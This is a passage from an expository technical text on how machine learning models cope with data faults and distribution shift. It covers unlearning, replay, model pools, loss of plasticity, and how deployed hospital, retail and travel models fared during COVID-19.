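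These methods depend on finding the bad data. Goel (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found that most of them, and even complete retraining without the flagged examples, need most of the manipulated data to be identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods start to degrade rapidly when less than about 80% is identified. Deleting only the data that arrived after an alarm could easily fall short of this. In the earlier example, the detector ADWIN took 226 examples to raise an alarm, so this approach would miss 45% of the bad data from a fault that lasts 500 examples. A repair log or a second sensor can help date the start of the fault more precisely.

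### Replaying clean examples

Replay limits the second drop by mixing stored examples from before the event into training during the event. Du (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. The networks largely forgot the early pairs under plain sequential training, but kept most of their accuracy on them when about half of the training data came from a buffer of about 1,000 examples.

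How the program fills the buffer determines whether any clean data is left when the fault is repaired. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a review of the field, describes two common designs. A ring buffer overwrites its oldest examples, so one that holds 1,000 examples has no clean data left after 1,000 faulty ones. Reservoir sampling gives every past example an equal chance of being in the buffer, so after 10,000 clean examples and 1,000 faulty ones, about 91% of the buffer is clean.

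Replay works best when the inputs differ between the two conditions. A photograph of a red cube looks different in the dark, so a sufficiently flexible network can learn both versions. The miscalibrated thermometer is harder, because the same reading of 1 degree means frost during the fault and no frost afterwards. If half of the training examples come from before the fault, the temperature model settles halfway between the two levels and is wrong by one degree both during the fault and after the repair. An extra input that records whether the sensor is faulty would resolve the conflict, but only once somebody has discovered the fault.

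After a real and lasting change, replaying stored examples keeps training the model on the old rule. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) changed classes that its image classifiers had already learned, and compared buffers of 500 and 5,000 examples. The larger buffers made the damage worse, perhaps because they left the network more dependent on outdated examples. Updating the buffer to match the new data restored performance, as did relearning everything. But on the largest dataset, a small buffer was not enough for the network to recover.

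### Keeping a pool of past models

Many conditions recur, such as a lamp failure that happens every winter or the increase in shoppers every December. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) defines recurring drift as a sequence in which the pattern at time t₁ is absent at t₂ and active again at t₃. By this definition, even a single fault and its repair form a recurring drift, because the normal pattern disappears and then returns. The proposed system keeps a separate forecaster for each pattern and retrieves it when the pattern returns.

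The program then has to recognise the returning pattern. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025), a survey, describes two approaches. One treats two patterns as the same if the models trained on them make similar predictions over a period, and the other compares clusters of inputs. Comparing inputs needs no labels, but it misses pure concept drift. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) therefore represents each pattern with a stored "fingerprint" that combines information from labels and inputs.

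In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured when a pool is worth keeping. They used TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables that adapts through the labelled rows in its context while its parameters stay fixed. Their program, MICE, splits the stream where it detects changes and stores up to 12 sets of at most 1,000 rows each. It also keeps sets of the latest 100, 300 and 1,000 rows. After each batch of 100 labelled rows, it weights each set in proportion to e^(−10 × loss), using the set's average loss on that batch. A stored set with a loss of 0.2 gets 148 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7, so a set that matches a returning pattern can dominate after one labelled batch.

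The benefit depends on how quickly the network could relearn the pattern. Patterns in which the classes formed 5 clusters took about 50 rows to learn, while those with 100 clusters took more than 1,000. For a visit of J batches, the average gain in accuracy is approximately

(1/J) × Σ max(0, stored accuracy − relearned accuracy after j batches)

where j runs from 1 to J − 1. Suppose that a stored set gives 90% accuracy, and that relearning gives 60%, 70%, 78% and 84% after one to four batches. If the pattern stays for five batches, the gain is (30 + 20 + 12 + 6)/5, or 13.6 points. If it stays for 20 batches and relearning reaches 87%, 89% and then 90% over the next three, the gain is only 3.6 points. In tests with known boundaries, the formula was within 0.7 points of the measured gain.

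The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three groups of streams. "Reset" empties the context whenever the detector DDM signals a drift.

| Method | Clustered patterns (24 streams) | Standard artificial patterns (30 streams) | Real data (29 streams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 rows | 61.9 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Reset | 84.1 | 94.8 | 81.5 |
| Three recent windows combined | 81.6 | 94.6 | 83.0 |
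| MICE | 86.4 | 95.0 | 83.8 |

On the artificial streams, most of the improvement came from discarding outdated rows, which a reset also does. The pool helped more when patterns were hard to relearn. On real data, resets hurt performance, presumably because they often discarded rows that were still useful. MICE did better than using only the latest 1,000 rows on 24 of the 29 real streams and was never more than 0.23 points behind. Its largest gain, 4.7 points, was on a stream with a daily cycle.

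A longer memory often worked just as well. Using the latest 3,000 rows gave better results than a version of MICE with fixed-length segments on 21 of the 29 real streams, and took less than half the computing time. That version of MICE still had a slightly higher average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes. A pool is therefore most useful when distinct conditions return after a long absence and take a long time to relearn.

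Each stored set also has to contain only one pattern. On eight artificial streams, stored sets of 500 rows whose boundaries lined up exactly with the changes gave 3.1 points more accuracy than resets. When Wu and colleagues shifted the changes by 200 rows, so that the sets mixed two patterns, the stored sets gave 3.7 points less accuracy than resets. Similarly, a model saved as "normal" after a fault began could be a poor one to reactivate.

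### Faults early in training

All of these remedies except restoring a copy assume that clean data can still correct the model, which is not always true. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, then on sharp ones for 160 passes. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. When they blurred the images for 40 passes at different points in training, the blur did the most damage if it started around pass 30, and little or none if it started late.

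The lasting damage also occurred with a constant step size, so a shrinking step size can't be the whole explanation. However, Pawlak's later experiments nearly closed the gap by restoring the step size. Networks recovered from flipped images and swapped labels, which suggests that the lasting damage comes from never learning to use fine detail.

A model that has trained on clean data for a long time before deployment should be fairly safe from the lasting effects of disruption early in training. These effects are more likely when a new sensor is added. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network received images from two sensors, one of which was blurred at first. After the blur ended, the network still relied mainly on the other sensor. Its accuracy fell less than its use of the once-blurred sensor, so an accuracy curve would largely hide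 the problem until the other sensor failed.

### Loss of plasticity

Repeated changes can also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training. In catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, the network loses old skills but may relearn them as quickly as before. After a repair, forgetting causes a drop in accuracy, while loss of plasticity makes recovery slower or less complete with each disruption.

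Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a sequence of simple tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In each task, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples, then moved to another pair without starting afresh. The pairs were random, so the tasks did not get harder. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

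Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. They trained a network on 5 classes from CIFAR-100 and then added 5 at a time. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk, then performed worse and worse as the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about three million steps. In the networks, many units had become nearly inactive or had started to duplicate one another, and the weights had grown.

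Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. For each unit, the program keeps a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. This measures how much the unit contributes to the next layer.
2. At each step, it allows a tiny fraction of the units to be replaced, for example one in 100,000. In a layer of 512 units, this amounts to one replacement about every 200 steps.
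3. It picks the unit with the smallest contribution and gives it new random incoming weights. The outgoing weights start at zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's predictions.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a fixed number of steps, such as 1,000, because a unit with outgoing weights of zero would otherwise be the next to go.

With this method, the network lost no plasticity on CIFAR-100 and performed best on the ImageNet tasks. The researchers concluded that lasting learning requires a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their results don't fully support this, because L2 regularisation, which only penalises large weights, also kept improving performance for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

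### What later studies confirmed and disputed

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, confirmed the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. One of the three researchers had also worked on the 2024 study. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly. The smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh.

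The number of language blocks before the decline grew with the number of parameters P as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, although such a model would be three times the size of the largest one tested. The effect was small, and differences between the languages often obscured it. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so models can lose plasticity without abrupt changes in the data.

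Abrupt changes can make the loss of plasticity much worse, however. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits with random labels, which they redrew for each task. With abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training data fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each task turned into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Mixing old and new data in changing proportions had a similar effect on language tasks, so engineers could soften an abrupt change with stored data. But this would also delay adaptation just after a shock, when it matters most.

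Two results count against the claim that a random component is always necessary. Liu and Mou's gradual transitions preserved most of the network's plasticity without one. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past examples and processed them with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Loss of plasticity disappeared in several kinds of task, without regularisation or changes to backpropagation. In Liu and Mou's tests, L2 regularisation kept a large image network close to perfect accuracy, but a small network failed as quickly with it as without it.

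The cause is also unsettled. Inactive units were prominent in the 2024 study, but the 12-million-parameter language model had the most severe loss even though its share of inactive units did not grow after the fifth cycle. The decline did not consistently match either weight size or changes in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text.

Most of these experiments involved dozens to thousands of changes, or very long training. The sorting robot's worsening drops came after only a few changes, so its shrinking step size is a more likely explanation than loss of plasticity. In a system that runs for years, engineers can test for loss of plasticity by training a copy of the current model and a freshly initialised network on the same recent data. If the fresh network ends up more accurate, the current model has lost plasticity, and waiting for more clean data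 is unlikely to be the best way to recover.

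## What COVID-19 did to other deployed models

COVID-19 began abruptly and faded unevenly, so the data reaching deployed models changed suddenly and then only partly returned to normal. Outside electricity, most published measurements come from hospitals and concern frozen models, so they show how far performance falls, and whether it recovers, when a model isn't updated. Retail and travel companies generally retrained their models on recent data, and some hospital forecasts were updated every month. Several of the hospital models never guided real decisions. Researchers trained them on stored records and simulated their use during the pandemic.

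### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program, scores hospital patients and alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before the week of the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, or alerts for 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%. The share was 23% in the last week of the count, so they observed no recovery.

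Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the usual 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients.

The inputs had clearly shifted, but Wong and colleagues measured the volume of alerts, not their accuracy. Many COVID-19 patients became severely ill, so the extra alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts can overload staff, and hospital procedures for sepsis often assume a bacterial infection. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The problem has outlasted the pandemic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined the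 program's second version on 227,091 hospital stays and still found a high alert burden.

### Frozen models that became less accurate

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) did measure accuracy in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*. They trained a model on 40,309 visits to an emergency department in Southampton, England, to predict which patients would need a hospital bed. Its AUC, the ranking score from the advertising example, fell from 0.856 on visits after the training period but before the pandemic to 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the pandemic. The data end in April 2020, too early to show a recovery.

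The model's average precision rose at the same time, but only because a larger share of patients needed admission, the same case-mix effect as in the screening example. At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the model wrongly flagged more patients who went home.

The pandemic caused a real shift in the hospital's patients and also disrupted its data. Fewer people came in with wounds or head injuries, and staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients. The hospital's software had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". When the hospital added the category, a model trained earlier could only treat it as missing information.

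Duckworth and colleagues also tracked how much each input contributed to the predictions. Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important, and the recorded complaint became less important. These changes were visible in March 2020, before the AUC had measurably fallen, so they could serve as an early warning. But they did not show whether the relation between inputs and admissions had changed, or whether there were simply more patients of a kind the model had always handled badly.

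An airline's model did much worse. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that predicted whether a customer would buy an add-on to a ticket. Its AUC fell from 0.75 in training, on data from March to December 2019, to 0.50 in use, which is no better than chance. Some of this drop might have happened even without the pandemic, since models often do worse in use than in training.

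The pandemic changed the distribution of the model's inputs, as customers booked closer to departure, travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets. It also changed the probability that a given kind of customer would buy an add-on, which is concept drift. To detect the concept drift, the researchers used a method that needed labelled data from the pandemic. They gave it data from March to August 2020 and tested it on September. An airline could hardly have waited six months for that data. The researchers did not test a correction or report a recovery.

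A frozen model can also remain inaccurate after a shock has passed. Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, predicted the number of patients in each shift from the calendar and the numbers of residents and tourists. They trained a random forest on data from December 2015 to February 2018, then tested it on the year before the pandemic and, without retraining, on 2022. The average error, measured as a percentage of the mean of the forecast and the actual number, rose from 9.0% to 14.9% for morning shifts and from 10.3% to 15.8% for afternoon shifts. According to the paper's text, the night shift forecasts did not get worse, but in its tables their error also rose, from 12.1% to 15.3%.

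The same date and population now corresponded to a different number of patients. Some of the extra error may come from the model's age rather than the pandemic. The model was about four years old in 2022, compared with one to two years in the first test, and patient numbers had been growing steadily. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast more patients than the highest number in that data.

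### Recovery without retraining, and a test of retraining

Some frozen models recovered because conditions returned to the old pattern. *Daily surgery caseload prediction* reports a hospital model's average error for each of the first six months of 2020: 12%, 9%, 21%, 59%, 17% and 10%. The error peaked in April, when a lockdown restricted elective surgery. By June it was back in its earlier range, presumably because surgery had returned to its usual pattern.

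Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, compared frozen and retrained models that predicted which patients at a Munich hospital would die after surgery. The frozen models used training data up to March 2020, and the retrained models added data from the first wave, in April and May 2020. The table gives the AUC of an ensemble of decision trees and of a neural network.

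| Test data | Trees, frozen | Trees, first wave added | Network, frozen | Network, first wave added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training period | 0.951 | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| First wave, April–May 2020 | 0.914 | – | 0.914 | – |
| June–September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.747 |
| Second wave, October 2020–May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.912 |
| June–October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.884 |

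The frozen trees recovered almost completely with no new data. Just after the first wave, the retrained models did worse than the frozen ones, so Andonov and colleagues advise against retraining too early when a change may be temporary.

The advice is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. First-wave patients made up just 2% of the retrained models' training data, which seems too small a share to explain how much worse those models did. The retrained models also scored lower on held-out data, about 98% of which came from before the pandemic. Much of the difference may therefore come from tuning each model separately. For example, the retrained tree model used 275 inputs and the frozen one used 587. Only 61 patients died between June and September 2020, so the 95% intervals for the two tree models overlap widely.

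Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), from the same hospital, then asked whether a model could have been prepared in advance. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, they trained 269 models on data up to the end of 2019. The average AUC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in both periods, so a change in the death rate doesn't explain the drop. But all the models were tested on the same 22 deaths in the first wave, so the large number of models adds little certainty.

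The team tried giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months, and rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these prevented the fall. This is unsurprising, since data from late 2019 contain no more information about a pandemic than data from 2014. The paper describes the weights as multiplying the input values. If so, the first method changed the measurements rather than each patient's influence on training, so it was not a proper test of down-weighting.

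### What regular retraining achieved

Retraining helped more clearly over several years. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits in Perth, Australia, from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. They compared this frozen model with versions retrained every six months or every quarter.

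| Version | Mean AUC | Error in beds per day | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.875 | 7.42 | 0.047 |
| Retrained half-yearly | 0.893 | 4.02 | 0.026 |
| Retrained quarterly | 0.892 | 4.48 | 0.028 |

The versions performed similarly in 2018, and the gap between them widened most noticeably after the third quarter of 2020. The worst quarter was the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave. Retraining twice as often had no measurable benefit. One likely reason is that each retraining weighted all past data equally, so the first quarter of 2022 made up only about 4% of the data at the next quarterly retraining. Bed forecasts got worse over the years even with retraining, although the AUC of the retrained versions improved. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed this problem, because a model can rank patients well and still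 predict too many or too few admissions overall.

Companies with faster data streams instead trained their models on a shorter period of recent data. The grocery delivery service Instacart uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a metric of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, when shoppers stockpiled toilet paper, eggs and other goods. The same item in the same shop was now less likely to be in stock. Engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, adjusted the model's settings and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had risen to about 85%, regaining three quarters of the loss.

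The food delivery company DoorDash came to the opposite conclusion about its demand forecasts. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, reports that the old model, trained on eight weeks of data, severely underpredicted orders when restrictions began. It then partly recovered, probably because recent demand was one of its inputs. Training on a full year of data improved the forecasts significantly, even though much of that data was out of date. In a three-week test, the new model's daily score was within the target range 95% of the time, against 67% for the old one. But the engineers had also redesigned some inputs and aimed the new model at the middle of the range instead of its upper edge. The change of aim alone should put more scores within the range.

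For delivery times, however, DoorDash did switch to a shorter training period. A company representative told Fortune (2021) that emptier roads had made deliveries faster, and that the company cut the training data from about three months to two weeks or even two days. The two choices are compatible because demand depends on weekdays, holidays and seasons, which a few weeks of data can't cover, whereas thousands of deliveries reveal a change in travel speed within days. Whether there is enough new data for retraining thus depends more on the number of informative outcomes than on the time elapsed. For example, Instacart scored hundreds of millions of items at a time, while the Munich hospital had 22 deaths in two months.

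More data can't help a model whose structure no longer fits. Airbnb, which arranges holiday rentals, forecasts revenue partly from the time between booking and travel, and Katz describes in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* how the pandemic changed the distribution of these times. The forecasts for places with little data also drew on data from similar places, which stopped working when some markets recovered quickly and others stayed flat. Katz reports in *How we knew COVID was over* that retraining the same model left its error at about three times the earlier level. Engineers then changed the model to draw on neighbouring places and those with a similar recovery, which cut the error by a little over half. Katz also notes in *When history fails you, borrow from geography* that the failing models gave narrow uncertainty intervals around wrong answers.

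### Forecasts that update every month

*The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* (Napoli, Smith-Shain and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts of monthly visits to four US emergency departments. The forecasts used exponential smoothing, which adjusts to each month's outcome and discounts old data much as the farm model does. The average error was 3.9% in the 23 months before the pandemic, 15.2% in the next 25 months and 6.5% in the 14 months after that. The table gives the percentage error for the three departments that treat adults. Holt-Winters is a form of smoothing that tracks the level, trend and seasonal pattern separately. Here it starts from 12 or 24 months of data.

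| Method | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without seasons | 5.01 | 12.99 | 5.57 |
| Excel's seasonal smoothing | 2.18 | 16.69 | 4.26 |
| Holt-Winters, 12 months | 2.36 | 8.92 | 4.11 |
| Holt-Winters, 24 months | 2.59 | 8.93 | 3.98 |

The non-seasonal method's error returned to within about 10% of its old level, while the seasonal methods' errors stayed 54% to 95% above theirs. A seasonal model updates its estimate for April only when an April arrives, so the abnormal April of 2020 may have distorted its forecasts for the next two Aprils. The seasonal pattern itself may also have changed. The seasonal methods still had lower errors than the non-seasonal one, so dropping the seasons would not have helped.

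*Forecasting admissions in psychiatric hospitals before and during Covid-19* found little difference between forecasting horizons before the pandemic, but weekly models adjusted to the shock faster than those that forecast further ahead. A weekly forecast can use much more recent outcomes than a yearly one.

### Keeping or removing pandemic data

Engineers who retrain a model after the pandemic have to decide what to do with the data from the abnormal years. Suppose a hospital received 100 emergency patients a day for three years, then 80 a day for two pandemic years. A model that weights all five years equally forecasts 92, while one trained without the pandemic years forecasts 100. If the number returns to 100, the first model is off by 8 and the second is correct. If it settles at 90, the first is off by only 2 and the second by 10. The right choice depends on how far the old pattern returns,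 which only data from after the pandemic can show.

Few studies have compared the options directly. *Time-series-based forecasting of accident-related referrals to Maharaj Nakorn Chiang Mai Hospital* forecast referrals to a Thai hospital for 2023 and 2024. A model trained without the data from 2019 to 2022 had a mean absolute error of 39.8, compared with 19.0 for a model that kept those years but left out 2007 to 2010. This seems to favour keeping pandemic data, but removing it also left the first model with nothing more recent than 2018. A third version, apparently trained without either period, had an error of 22.3, so the loss of recent data can't be the whole explanation. The paper also reports a root mean square error of 13.1 for the third version, which must be a mistake because root mean square error is never smaller than mean absolute error.

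DoorDash tried using fewer examples from before the pandemic and, separately, fewer from the pandemic's volatile first phase. Cai reports that the changes either made no real difference or made the forecasts worse, but gives no figures. The Balearic study removed data from March 2020 to December 2021, but its model trained only on earlier data, so removing those months did not test retraining.

During the pandemic, Airbnb guests changed when they cancelled, and a forecasting model incorporated the new timing. When behaviour returned to normal, routine retraining left the outdated assumption in place, and the forecasts kept missing in the same direction until engineers removed it. In another case, a large event brought many bookings forward in one market. Engineers retrained the model early, and its next two forecasts were too high because the retraining treated the unusual quarter as a lasting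 change. Katz recommends retraining when only the numbers have drifted, changing the model's structure when errors persist in one direction, and leaving the model alone when a miss is within its usual range. The account gives no error figures for either case, and its charts of them use synthetic data.

Engineers can also keep the abnormal data and label them. The index of government restrictions that improved French electricity forecasts served as such a label, letting the model treat lockdown days differently from other days. This method requires a good record of when the unusual conditions held, and it helps little with a new kind of shock.

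### Few controls and few reports of success

The pandemic reached nearly every hospital, airline and shop at about the same time, so researchers had no similar, unaffected group for comparison. The best available substitute is a frozen copy of the model, but only a few of these studies ran one alongside a retrained version. The sepsis study could compare hospitals before and after their first COVID-19 cases, but it had no hospitals without cases to compare them with.

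Organisations also changed their rules during the shock. Instacart let retailers set purchase limits, which it tracked across more than 25,000 stores. These limits should have kept more goods on the shelves, and the first wave of stockpiling may have passed by June. The rise from 61% to 85% therefore combines better training, more frequent predictions, new rules and less stockpiling, and nobody published what the old model would have scored in June.

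Models that kept working through the pandemic get less attention, so the published record probably makes its effects look worse than they were on average. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* describes one such model, which predicts infection risk among rehabilitation patients. It was trained on data from 2018 and 2019 and kept an AUC of about 0.708 on patients from 2020 to 2025. Neither its main inputs nor the infection rate had changed significantly, so the model had little to adapt to.
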